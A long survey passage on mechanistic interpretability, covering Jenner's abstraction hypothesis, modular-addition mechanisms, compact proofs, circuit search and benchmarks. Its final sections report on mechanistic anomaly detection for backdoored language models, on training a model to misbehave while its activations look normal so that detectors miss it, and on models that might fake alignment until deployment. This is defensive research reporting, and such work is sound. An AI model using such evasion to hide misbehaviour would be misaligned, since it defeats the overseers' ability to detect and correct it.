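If the inputs are always binary, the two networks are interchangeable. Otherwise, even many tests can miss the difference between them. The four binary inputs are the corners of a square, and the networks agree everywhere on its edges, such as at (0.3, 0) and (1, 0.7), but disagree everywhere inside it. Someone who varied one input from 0 to 1 while keeping the other at 0 or 1 would therefore never see a difference.

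Someone who knows the mechanisms can predict the disagreement without running either network. The counting network's output depends only on the sum of the inputs, so it must be the same for (½, ½) and (1, 0). The comparing network's output depends only on their difference, so it must be the same for (½, ½) and (0, 0). These formulas are short enough that one could also compare the two functions directly, but Jenner's hypothesis is about computations that are too complicated for that.

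### Short proofs and shared structure

Jenner also makes a related conjecture that if a short proof shows that two circuits behave the same, it essentially works by showing that they are structurally very similar. A weaker version is only that some proof of similar length shows that the circuits are equal up to an abstraction.

For example, suppose two programs read 100 binary inputs one at a time and report whether the number of ones is odd. The first counts the ones and checks at the end whether the count is odd. The second keeps a single bit and flips it whenever it reads a 1. Checking that the programs always agree by trying every input would take 2^100 runs, or about 10^30. To prove that they agree, we only need to show that the bit correctly indicates whether the count is odd at the start, and that it stays correct after each input. This proof relies on an abstraction the programs share,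 since "odd or even" is a consistent abstraction of the count.

Other short proofs fit the conjecture less well. One program adds up the numbers from 1 to n in a loop, and another calculates n(n + 1)/2. We can prove that they agree by showing that the loop's total after i additions is always i(i + 1)/2, but the second program never computes these partial totals. The only obvious abstraction the two programs share is the black box, which is common to any two programs with the same behaviour. Jenner would not be surprised if every reasonable precise version of the conjecture turned out to be false, but he guesses that it often holds for the circuits and programs people come across in practice.

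### Clocks, pizzas and remainders

Both the hypothesis and the conjecture assume that we can tell whether two computations have similar structure. Research on modular addition shows how much the answer depends on the level of description. The task is to find the remainder when a + b is divided by a fixed number n, often a prime such as 59.

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer does this. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, summarise the result. The network places each number on a circle, at the point

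(cos(2πfa/n), sin(2πfa/n))

where f is a whole number called the frequency. It does this for several frequencies at once, between three and eight in the networks Nanda and colleagues studied. For each frequency, it then adds the angles of a and b. On an ordinary clock face, where n is 12 and f is 1, the number 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150 degrees. The angles add up to 420 degrees, which is the same direction as 60 degrees, the position of 2. The network has to multiply coordinates to do this, because cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y.

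Each possible answer c then gets a score, the sum of cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n) over all the frequencies f. The correct answer scores highest. With n = 59 and only the frequency 1, the correct answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.994, so a little noise could cause a mistake. Using several frequencies widens the gap, since a wrong answer that scores high on one usually scores low on another.

Zhong and colleagues, also in 2023, named this the "clock" algorithm and described an alternative, the "pizza" algorithm, which averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The midpoint between 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 7, and doubling 7 gives 14, which is again 2. Averaging requires no multiplication, but the midpoint's distance from the centre depends on how far apart the two numbers are. The midpoint between 3 and 9 is the centre, which has no direction, so the network cannot use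 that frequency to add them. They reported that transformers with trainable attention learned clocks, that those with constant attention learned pizzas, and that a single network could contain both.

McCracken and colleagues argue that clocks and pizzas are two ways of carrying out the same, more abstract algorithm. They model it on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about reconstructing a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the number to a set of candidates, and 10 is the only candidate in both sets.

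A unit in a trained network does something similar but less exact. It is active when the answer belongs to a set of numbers that are close together on the circle for its frequency. Units with other frequencies pick out other sets, and the network chooses the answer with the most support. This works even if n is prime and so has no smaller factors to divide by. McCracken and colleagues compare clocks and pizzas to two programs that run the same search procedure with different data structures.

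The researchers tested this account on networks with one to four layers, with and without attention. The account predicts that the total input to a first-layer unit is a wave in a plus a wave in b. Across a wide range of training settings, the networks remained accurate when they replaced the units' real inputs with ideal waves. The number of frequencies also grew with the logarithm of n, as their theory predicts.

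Several of the same researchers later questioned whether clocks and pizzas differ even at the lower level. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In its first layer after attention, the units for one frequency formed the filled disc expected of a pizza, and two directions accounted for over 99 per cent of the variation. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice. Networks that receive a and b side by side instead kept the two circles separate, which produces a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Because the disc is a flattened torus, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues place both in one family.

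Networks can also differ in their frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how the random weights at the start of training determine which frequencies a network ends up with. "Do these networks use the same mechanism?" therefore has a different answer at each level of description:

| What the description keeps | What it treats as the same |
|---|---|
| The exact weights | Identical copies only |
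| The frequencies | Networks that settled on the same frequencies |
| The shape formed by the first layer | All disc networks, or all torus networks |
| Overlapping sets of candidates | All the trained networks described above |
| Inputs and outputs | These networks and a program that divides and takes the remainder |

Sun and Toneva use "interpretation" for a description at a chosen level of abstraction, because they found that defining "same algorithm" without a level leads to pathological definitions of equivalence. Jenner's hypothesis also has to specify a level. At the bottom of the table, approximating the structure only means approximating the behaviour, and at the top it means copying the network, so the hypothesis is interesting only for the levels in between.

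### Proofs that use the mechanism

According to *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Nanda and colleagues' account of modular addition did not explain how the network's feed-forward layer computes scores of the required form. Zhong and colleagues described that layer by going through every input. Their description is accurate, but it does not compress the layer's behaviour, and the same approach would be impossible for a larger task. A better test of understanding is whether we can establish what a network does with less work than running it on every input.

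Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used this idea for the most direct test so far of Jenner's hypothesis, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained small transformers to output the largest of K numbers. In the main experiment, K was 4 and the numbers ran from 0 to 63, which allows about 16.8 million inputs. They trained 151 models from different random starting points, with an average accuracy of 99.92 per cent, and checked their technique on 604 more models with other values of K.

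Each proof shows that a model's accuracy is at least some number b. This is close to the guarantee Jenner imagined, because Python's built-in "max" function is a simple program and the network provably agrees with it on at least a fraction b of inputs.

A proof has two parts: a calculation that takes in the weights and returns b, a lower bound on the model's accuracy, and a mathematical argument that b never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights. The calculation is by far the longer part, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by counting the calculation's arithmetic operations. They measure tightness by dividing b by the true accuracy. Running the model on every input gives a perfect bound but takes the most computation, while a bound of zero takes none, because accuracy is never below zero.

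Between these extremes, the researchers used what they had learned about the mechanism. Each model has a single attention head, which gives more attention to larger numbers, almost regardless of their order, and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. If the largest number is 50 and the next is 47, 50 gets about 40 times as much attention, and the model outputs 50.

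The first shortcut follows from the architecture. Gross and colleagues prove that such a model is right about a sequence if it is right about certain simpler ones, which contain only the largest number, the last number and at most one other. This means they need to check combinations of three numbers instead of four. In shorter proofs, they consider only two numbers at a time. For instance, they assume that attention depends only on a number's size, and put a limit on the error this causes. There are 100 variants of these shorter proofs, making 102 strategies in total.

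| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47 | 99.9% |
| Three numbers at a time | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Two numbers at a time | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| The same, without regrouping | 2^21 | 34.9% |
| The proof whose cost grows most slowly with model size | 2^21 | 28.3% |

The second proof takes about 4 million times less work than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The "regrouping" in the table shows how knowing a mechanism can improve a bound without making the proof longer. Suppose one part of a model contributes +y to a score and another contributes −y, where y is between 0 and 63. The total is always 0. But taking the worst case for each part separately gives 0 and −63, which assumes that y is both 0 and 63. Someone who knows which parts vary with y can group them before looking for the worst case.

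Gross and colleagues also measured how much each proof leaves unexplained. They counted the numbers still needed to describe the model's behaviour if the proof's assumptions were true. Running the model on every input leaves about 2^30 numbers, one for each of the 64 possible answers to each sequence. The second proof leaves 2^14, and the shorter ones leave 2^12 or 2^13. Proofs that left less unexplained tended to be shorter. Among proofs of the same length, bounds were tighter for models in which attention depended almost entirely on the size of the input number, so a more faithful explanation gave a better guarantee.

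*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a general method for grading explanations that researchers have found in other ways. A tighter bound indicates a more accurate explanation, and a shorter calculation indicates a simpler one. A compact proof is stricter than causal scrubbing because it has to assume the worst values that the unexplained parts of a network could take. Causal scrubbing replaces those parts with their values on random inputs.

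*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied the approach to a family of tasks that includes modular addition and combining rearrangements of a list. It uses an interpretation of the network to build an idealised copy, then calculates how far the right answer's score is above the next highest in that copy. It also calculates a limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the copy's. If the gap is too large for that difference to close, the real network must also give the right answer. This method gave useful bounds on accuracy for a majority of the trained models.

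These results support Jenner's hypothesis, but the researchers designed their short proofs around their own interpretation, so the experiment could not have found a short proof unrelated to the mechanism. The shortest proofs also guarantee far less than the models achieve.

### Small errors that add up

The bounds are loose because an interpretation never matches a network exactly, and a proof must allow for the worst way the remaining errors could combine, even if they look like noise. Gross and colleagues found that attention in their models depended almost entirely on the number's size. The attention scores come from multiplying several weight matrices, so a proof that takes less computation would simplify each matrix separately, introducing a small error each time. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the bound on accuracy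 worthless.

A million errors of 0.001, each equally likely to be positive or negative, typically add up to about 1 in magnitude, but to 1,000 in the worst case, where all the signs agree. To rule out the worst case, we need a reason why the signs do not all agree. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, human-readable reason, in which case more interpretability research would not help. They suggest settling for heuristic arguments, which estimate the typical case instead of proving a limit for the worst one.

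The same problem appears in an attempt to produce the proofs automatically. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) starts with a crosscoder, a separate network trained to describe the activations of many layers with one shared list of features. In principle, anyone could turn a crosscoder into a proof by following the error from layer to layer:

error after a layer ≤ K · (error before the layer) + new error

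Here K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference. If K were 2 in each of ten layers, the bound would multiply an error at the start by 1,024. Part of the new error comes from features affecting one another inside a layer, while the proof treats them separately. With current crosscoders, the bounds are informative for a single feed-forward layer but guarantee nothing for a whole model, even a small one with 33 million weights that writes children's stories.

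So far, studying internal structure has given guarantees only for toy tasks. This is consistent with the hypothesis, which is only that this approach is more tractable than the alternatives. But no one has used the approach to get a robust approximation of the kind of complicated computation Jenner had in mind.

### When a behavioural substitute is enough

Sometimes we don't need to know the mechanism, because there are few enough possible inputs to check them all. Modular addition with n = 59 has only 3,481 input pairs, so a program that gives the same answer as the network on every pair is a perfect substitute, whether the network uses the Clock or the Pizza algorithm.

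Random tests are enough if we care only about average performance on a known range of inputs. Running one of Gross and colleagues' models on 10,000 random sequences would typically give its accuracy to within a tenth of a percentage point, which is much closer than the shorter proofs come. But the proof that checks three numbers at a time shows that the model gets particular sequences right, which the sample can't do for sequences it didn't include.

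A guarantee for untested inputs does not always require a simplified description of the mechanism either. Katz and colleagues used a solver that worked directly on the weights to prove properties of collision-warning networks, without needing to know what algorithm the networks used. This is an exception to Jenner's hypothesis, although the networks were small, with 300 ReLUs each.

Researchers can also train a substitute to be robust. They often study a language model's layer through a more readable substitute, a network trained to reproduce the layer's activations or output with only a few active units. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) calculated how far such substitutes can differ from the layer when someone rewords a sentence. In GPT-2, both the proven limit on this gap and the largest gap found by deliberate search were larger in later layers,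 so the method of proof did not explain the increase. A substitute that matched a layer on ordinary text did not necessarily match it on slightly different text.

Ladner and Althoff then retrained one stand-in to keep its worst-case error small, which lowered the proven limit on that error by about 90 per cent. They did this without working out how GPT-2 produces the activations. However, the task was easy, because the stand-in only had to reproduce the activations it was given. The guarantee covers only one layer and small regions around particular sentences.

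Describing a network's behaviour is not enough to answer questions about its mechanism. On the input (1, 1), setting the counting network's second hidden unit to zero changes the output. Doing the same in the comparing network has no effect, because both of its hidden units are already zero on that input. Anyone who wants to edit a network, or to know whether it reached an answer in its usual way, needs a description of the steps that network takes.

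## Searching for abstractions automatically

People found most of the explanations described so far by guessing an algorithm and then testing it. Jenner wanted to automate this work. In *Research agenda*, he hoped to define good abstractions and then, ideally, find an efficient algorithm that discovers them for any computation. He thought it more plausible that the search would be very hard in some cases. Researchers would then need special methods for the cases that matter in practice, or a general optimisation method that works well enough.

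### Splitting groups until they are consistent

If a computation has few enough memory states to list, a method called partition refinement finds the coarsest consistent abstraction that keeps a chosen distinction. Repeatedly applying Jenner's completion operator is a simple version of it. A faster version works backwards:

1. Group the memory states by the property we want to predict.
2. Pick one group as the target and find every state that one step takes into it.
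3. Split every group that contains both states of this kind and others.
4. Use the new groups as targets, and stop when no target splits anything.

If we want to know whether the counter's number ends in 0, this gives the same ten groups as the completion operator, one for each last digit.

The simple version may need almost as many rounds as there are states, and it looks at every state in each round. In 1971, John Hopcroft found a faster method. When a group that has already been used as a target splits in two, only the smaller part needs to be used again, because any state that steps into the original group but not into the smaller part must step into the larger one. Each time a state is part of a new target, that target is at most half the size of the last one that contained it, so with a million states, any one state is part of a new target at most about 20 times.

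This does not help with a large network, which has far too many memory states to list. Searches on networks therefore work with units and connections instead of memory states, and they allow leaky abstractions.

### Pruning a network to a circuit

The most common kind of search removes connections until only a circuit is left. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, compare several ways of doing this. In their graphs, a node is usually an attention head or a feed-forward layer, and an edge carries information from one node to a later one. One widely used method, edge attribution patching, works as follows:

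1. Choose a task and collect pairs of inputs with different correct answers, an original and a counterfactual.
2. Choose a score, such as how strongly the network prefers the original's answer to the counterfactual's.
3. Run the network on both inputs and record what each edge carries.
4. Calculate how steeply the score on the original input would change with a small change in what each edge carries.
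5. Multiply this slope by the difference between the edge's two recorded values. The product estimates how much the score would change if the edge carried its counterfactual value.
6. Average the estimates over all pairs and keep the edges with the largest effects.
7. Test the circuit by giving all the other edges their counterfactual values and checking whether the score survives.

Measuring each effect exactly would take a separate run for every edge, whereas a single backward pass gives the slopes for all edges. But estimates based on slopes can be wrong. Suppose the counting network's original input is (0, 1), the counterfactual is (1, 1) and the score is the output. If only the edge from x1 to h2 carries its counterfactual value, h2 rises from 0 to 1 and the output falls by 2. The estimated effect is zero, though, because on the original input h2 is exactly at the point where its relu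 switches on, and standard software treats the slope there as zero.

A refinement called integrated gradients averages the slopes at several points between the two inputs. With x1 at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, h2 is on at all five points and the estimate is correct.

Measuring one edge at a time can mislead even when each measurement is exact. If the original input is (0, 0) and the counterfactual is (1, 1), changing only one of the edges into h2 has no effect, because h2 switches on only when both its inputs are 1. Changing both edges lowers the output by 2. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) derives a general formula for such interactions between edges that enter the same node.

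Other methods evaluate many edges at once. They attach an adjustable switch to every edge and train the switches to leave as few edges on as possible while preserving the network's behaviour. Gao and colleagues did much the same with the nodes of their sparse models.

### How hard it is to find the best circuit

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked which of these search problems a fast algorithm could solve. They studied plain feed-forward networks and treated each unit as a separate part. A circuit is "sufficient" if it still gives the network's output when all other units are deleted.

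| Question | For given inputs | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Which circuit of at most u units is sufficient? | NP-complete | Probably harder still |
| Which sufficient circuit contains at least one known unit it cannot do without? | Fast | Unknown |
| Which set of at most u units changes the output when deleted? | NP-complete | At least as hard |
| Which units respond to every input on one list and to none on another? | Fast | Unknown |

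The first question is harder to answer for all inputs than for a given one, because a proposed circuit can be checked on one input by running it but is difficult to check on all of them. Limiting the number of layers or the size of the circuit does not remove the difficulty, and no fast algorithm can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest size, unless standard assumptions in complexity theory are wrong.

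Answering the second question means finding what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit. This is easy because we can delete units one at a time until the output first changes. The circuit just before the last deletion is sufficient, and we know it needs the unit we deleted last. It may still contain any number of useless units.

This helps to explain the mixed record of ACDC, an influential method from 2023 that tries removing components one at a time and leaves each one out if the behaviour barely changes. ACDC is fast, so it probably cannot solve the hard problems in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. Such a search can get stuck, as it does in the counting network on the input (1, 1). Deleting either hidden unit alone changes the output, so the search keeps both, although deleting both would leave the output correct.

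The other problem is that a circuit can be right on the tested inputs and wrong elsewhere, as that tiny circuit would be on (0, 1). Like the hardness results for verification, these results describe the worst case, so the problems could be easier for trained networks. Adolfi and colleagues think the experimental work so far is evidence against this. For given inputs, they also think it is practical to translate the NP-complete versions into logic puzzles and use existing solvers, which often do well.

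### Dividing a network into modules and merging its units

A search for modules keeps all the units but sorts them into groups. *Research agenda* points to work by Daniel Filan and others that does this with graph cuts. They treat the size of each weight as the strength of a connection and look for a division that keeps strong connections inside groups. The usual measure is the strength of the connections leaving a group divided by the total strength of all its units' connections, because minimising only the total strength between groups would tend to split off a single weakly connected unit.

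Filan and colleagues reported in 2021 that trained networks typically divide into groups more cleanly than networks with random initial weights. This suggests that training creates some modular structure, but the division does not show what each group computes. It can also depend on arbitrary features of the weights. For example, a relu unit's weights can be rescaled without changing what the network computes, but this changes the strengths of the unit's connections and so possibly the groups.

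In 2020, Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz proposed a different kind of grouping for verifying networks. Their method merges several units into one so that the smaller network's output is never below the original's. Any upper limit proved for the smaller network's output therefore also holds for the original's.

Suppose x1 and x2 lie between 0 and 1, and we want to prove that this network's output never exceeds 10:

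y = relu(x1 + 2·x2) + relu(2·x1 + x2) + relu(x1 + x2)

Increasing any of the three units increases the output. We can therefore merge them by taking the largest incoming weight from each input and adding up the outgoing weights, which gives 3·relu(2·x1 + 2·x2). At (1, 1) this is 12, which breaks the limit. But the original network outputs only 8 there, so the violation comes from the merging. We then split off the third unit and get

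2·relu(2·x1 + 2·x2) + relu(x1 + x2)

This never exceeds 10, so neither does the original network, and the proof needed two units instead of three. If the original had also broken the limit at (1, 1), we would have found a real violation.

The full method first splits each unit that pushes the output both up and down into units that each push it in only one known direction. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz added the method to an existing verification program and significantly improved its performance.

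Like partition refinement, this method starts with a coarse description and adds detail only where necessary. It does not satisfy Jenner's consistency condition, because the merged network's outputs differ from the original's. But the errors all go in one direction, which is enough for the proof. The merged network may be little help in understanding how the original works, since the merged units may have nothing in common except the direction of their effect.

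### Tests with a known answer

Researchers need to know the right circuit to check whether a search has found it. Tan and colleagues know of no established way to get a provably correct circuit for an ordinary trained transformer, so researchers build transformers whose circuits they know in advance. They write a program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer, and the compiler Tracr turns it into weights. Jenner suggested using Tracr to test whether a search could recover a program's abstractions from the compiled network.

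Compiled weights look unlike trained ones, so InterpBench adds a training stage. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) describes how this stage trains a new transformer to respond to interchange interventions as the program would, and penalises any contribution from parts outside the intended circuit. The finished weights resemble those of an ordinary network, but the circuit is known.

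Mueller and colleagues built such a transformer for the indirect-object task. They measured how often a search scores an edge in the true circuit above one outside it. Guessing gives about 0.5 and a perfect search gives 1. The best method, a version of edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, reached 0.81. Measuring each edge's effect exactly reached only 0.28, possibly because it was so slow that they used fewer examples.

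Tan and colleagues used 25 cases with known answers to train a second network to recognise circuits. On 16 other cases, its median score was 0.946. They also adapted a method from another field and fitted it to each case separately, which scored 0.950. The earlier score of 0.81 came from different test networks, so the increase does not measure progress. Older methods were also competitive on the new tests.

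### Scores on ordinary language models

For ordinary models, MIB measures how much of the network's preference for the right answer a circuit recovers:

f = (score of the circuit − score with every edge replaced) / (score of the network − score with every edge replaced)

A circuit that matches the whole network has f = 1. Each method has to produce circuits of many sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the edges upwards. Its score is the average distance between f and 1 over all sizes, so 0 is best. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a later competition on the same benchmark. The ranges below cover up to four language models.

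| Task | Random circuits | Best method for each model |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.69–0.75 | 0.01–0.03 |
| Arithmetic | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Simple multiple choice | 0.68–0.74 | 0.04–0.09 |
| School science, easy | 0.68–0.74 | 0.03–0.11 |
| School science, hard | 0.74 | 0.18 |

No single method was best in every case. Combining several methods helped, as did discarding edges whose effect changed sign between data samples. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) has since reported a method that beats the benchmark's original methods on three of five tasks for Llama 3.1 and comes second on the other two.

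The low scores are less impressive than they look, because circuits with under 1 per cent of the edges together contribute at most 0.01 to the average, as long as f stays between 0 and 1. A method can therefore score almost perfectly even if its smallest circuits, which are the easiest to understand, recover nothing.

The other half of the benchmark tests methods that search a network for the variables of an algorithm a person has proposed. Distributed alignment search was the best of the original methods, but its accuracy on the "carry the one" step in two-digit addition was only 65 per cent, even in Llama's best layer. The search may have missed the variable, or Llama may not add that way. On questions about cities, maps later trained with a non-linear step raised accuracy for a city's continent from 75 to about 84 per cent. Arad and colleagues warn that such maps might learn the variable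 themselves rather than find it in the network, as Sutter and colleagues had shown.

The scores used to choose between circuits can also be wrong. *CircuitKIT* (2026) notes that changing how the removed parts are replaced can reverse the ranking of search methods. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits found by four methods. In 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit whose output probabilities were closer to the model's gave the model's answer less often on new prompts.

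Some disagreement is expected, because close probabilities and identical answers are different goals, but its frequency depended heavily on the choice of replacement. In a task about comparing years, the worse of two edited circuits received the better score in 4.4 per cent of pairs when the replacements came from other prompts, and in 53.4 per cent when they were zeros. Geng and colleagues attribute such errors partly to the unusual inputs a circuit receives when everything around it has changed. Restoring some of the original signals reversed 96 of 100 selected errors.

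### Language models as researchers

After researchers find a circuit, they still have to work out what its parts do. *S^3martCirc* (2026) observes that most do this by hand. Khan and colleagues tested whether a language model could do it instead. Their system, HyVE, examines one component at a time. It writes and runs code to observe the component, proposes a role for it, and tests the proposal with an intervention. If the test refutes the proposal, HyVE tries again.

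They tested HyVE with four language models on 84 InterpBench circuits containing 163 components. The best model chose the right one of five role labels for 79 per cent of components, compared with 44 per cent for always choosing the most common label. Another model correctly described the overall task for 83 per cent of circuits. Detailed descriptions of components were weaker, with a best average score of 0.59 out of 1. The stronger models usually based their proposals on what they had observed. Most failures came later, from incomplete tests, code that did not run, or questions left unresolved. On an addition circuit in an ordinary Llama model, one version of HyVE explained 8 of 10 components correctly.

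Well-known circuits are poor tests of such systems. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent's explanations with six published analyses. The agent ran about 14 experiments per component, but did no better than the same language model when it received a fixed set of results and answered once. The model had apparently memorised at least one of the published findings and could guess others from superficial cues. The published answers were also not always reliable. For example, one attention head that was described as attending to the previous token did so most strongly in only 42 per cent of a broader set of examples. Haklay and colleagues therefore propose testing whether components with the same described function are interchangeable, which requires no published answer.

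Agents can also search for the parts of a model to explain. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, present a system that writes sets of prompts, looks for features that distinguish them, and tests competing explanations of each feature. Its explanations were better than those a model gave in one attempt.

### Beyond circuits and modules

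One of Jenner's main uncertainties was whether any useful abstractions exist beyond circuits and modules. He also worried that a successful theory might only lead interpretability researchers to do what they were already doing. Automatic searches have so far given little reason to drop either concern. Most return circuits, and the agents also describe a circuit's parts or group parts with similar roles.

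Three methods are partial exceptions. Alignment searches can find a variable spread across many units that belongs to no single component, but a person has to propose the algorithm first. The merged networks used in verification replace units with new ones that err in a known direction, so they are neither circuits nor modules in the usual sense, but each is designed to prove one property. Partition refinement is the only method here that considers every possible way of grouping memory states, so it could find a kind of abstraction nobody had thought of, but it works only on computations far smaller than a useful network.

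## What abstractions could do for AI alignment

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, including in situations nobody has tested. Jenner expected abstractions of computations to help mainly by automating interpretability and by detecting when a network reaches an answer in an unusual way. Researchers have since tested the detection idea on language models. There is less evidence for other proposed uses, such as estimating the risk of rare failures or defining what it means for a network to have a goal.

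### Flagging answers that come about in an unusual way

Mechanistic anomaly detection means flagging inputs on which a network reaches its output by a different mechanism than usual. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, proposed it in 2022. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a hypothetical network that predicts what the cameras in a vault will show. The network may predict a picture of a diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because somebody will steal it and tamper with the cameras. The predicted picture is the same in both cases, so only the way the network arrived at it could reveal the theft.

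Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels (2024), in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, turn this into a task that researchers can score. A detector gets the network and a set of trusted inputs, on which the network is assumed to work normally. It must then classify untrusted inputs as normal or anomalous without having seen any labelled anomalies. They acknowledge that there is no generally accepted definition of an anomalous mechanism.

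An abstraction could provide one. Suppose the trusted inputs to the counting network are (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). The circuit through h1 describes the network correctly on all three but fails on (1, 1), so we flag that input. A computer could find the description, check it and raise the flag without anyone reading the description or knowing that h1 counts ones.

The result depends on which description we choose. A description that includes the whole network never fails, so it never flags anything. Jenner and colleagues suggest searching for any explanation that works on the trusted inputs but fails on the new one, and flagging the new input if the search finds such an explanation. This can cause false alarms. If the trusted inputs are only (0, 0) and (0, 1), the rule "the output equals x2" fits both of them and fails on (1, 0), so the search would flag (1, 0) even though the counting network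 has the same hidden activations for it as for (0, 1). The search therefore has to exclude rules that fit the trusted inputs by accident. Researchers must choose which explanations to allow, just as they had to choose which alignment maps to allow.

### How well detectors work

Most detectors that researchers have tested are simpler than this. They treat the activations as a list of numbers and measure how unusual the list is. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) trained probes to predict a language model's answer from the activations in each layer. It then measured how far the probes' predictions on a new input were from their average on trusted inputs, using the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much the numbers normally vary. A difference of 5 is more unusual in a direction where trusted inputs typically vary by 1 than in one where they vary by 10.

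The experiment used "quirky" language models, which had learned to answer correctly if a question came from "Alice" and to use an unreliable rule of thumb if it came from "Bob". The detector was given only easy questions from Alice and then had to distinguish her hard questions from Bob's. Researchers score such detectors by the AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a random anomalous input a higher anomaly score than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. EleutherAI, the research group that ran the experiment, reports an average of 0.95.

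A detector could get this score just by detecting the name "Alice". *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) therefore uses 16 names of each kind and tests the detectors on names that did not appear in the trusted questions. The paper also tests features that are closer to a mechanism, such as an estimate of how much the answer would change if each attention head's activations were replaced with their average. The table gives average scores for two language models of similar size.

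| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Activations, comparison with the nearest trusted inputs | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Estimated effects of attention heads, same comparison | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Activations, with access to the unlabelled test questions | 0.94 | 0.79 |

Estimating the effects of attention heads gave no overall advantage. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* likewise reports that no mechanistic method consistently beat baselines that use only activations. Performance also varied widely between tasks. On arithmetic, the best detectors were almost perfect for both models. On judging a text's sentiment, the best detector for Llama scored only 0.74, even though Llama had learned to answer differently for the two kinds of name. EleutherAI concluded that its methods do not reliably detect some practically important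 anomalous behaviour that a model can develop, and gave the work a lower priority.

A more serious problem is that someone can train a network to fool these detectors. Bailey, Jenner and colleagues showed in 2024 that a language model can learn to misbehave while its activations look normal. They penalised the model during training whenever its activations made the misbehaviour easy to spot.

Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid looking at activations at all. Their method tests whether a new input depends on the same weights as the trusted ones:

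1. Make many small random changes to the trained weights, staying close to settings that work well on trusted inputs.
2. For each change, record the network's error on every trusted input.
3. For the new input, record how far the changed network moves away from the original network's answer.
4. Calculate how closely these numbers rise and fall together. If they hardly do, flag the input.

The counting network shows why this can work. Because h2 is zero for every binary input except (1, 1), a small change to the output weight of −2 changes the output, and therefore the error, only on (1, 1).

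Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested the method on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a trigger in the input. In one language model, the trigger was a special tag in the prompt. In another, it was a biography suggesting that the user was a software engineer. A third model was trained in a way that hides a backdoor from activation-based detectors.

| Backdoor | Best activation-based detector | New method |
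|---|---|---|
| Tag, after 1,024 training examples | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Tag, after 4,096 training examples | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Software engineer | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Hidden from activation-based detectors | 0.91 | 1.00 |

The method also did better than earlier defences on image networks. It averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier defence, on a scale from 0 to 1 where stopping attacks raises the score and losing accuracy lowers it. When backdoor examples made up only 0.1 per cent of the training data, the lead was smaller, with scores of 0.63 and 0.59.

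These are the best results so far for mechanistic anomaly detection, and they show that a signal about the mechanism can still be detected when the activations are no longer informative. But the hidden backdoor was designed to fool a different type of detector, so the experiment doesn't show whether an attacker could also fool this one. The method requires running the model many times and calculating how its error depends on the weights, while activation-based methods typically need one run per input. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest first using a detector that needs less computation, then using theirs for confirmation.

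A detector with a very high AUROC can still raise too many false alarms if anomalies are rare. Suppose ten of a million inputs are anomalous, and the detector catches all ten but also flags 5 per cent of the normal inputs. People would have to check about 50,000 false alarms to find the ten anomalies.

Backdoors may also be a poor stand-in for the failures that matter most. Jenner and colleagues point out that developers of a backdoor explicitly train the model to misbehave, whereas a model that only pretends to be aligned might misbehave for the first time after deployment. A detector could do well on every available benchmark and still miss such a model.

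### Estimating behaviour without running the network

ARC wants a theory of what it means to explain a network's behaviour, and its candidate is the heuristic argument. *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu, describes heuristic arguments as reasoning that treats quantities as independent until someone points out a connection between them.

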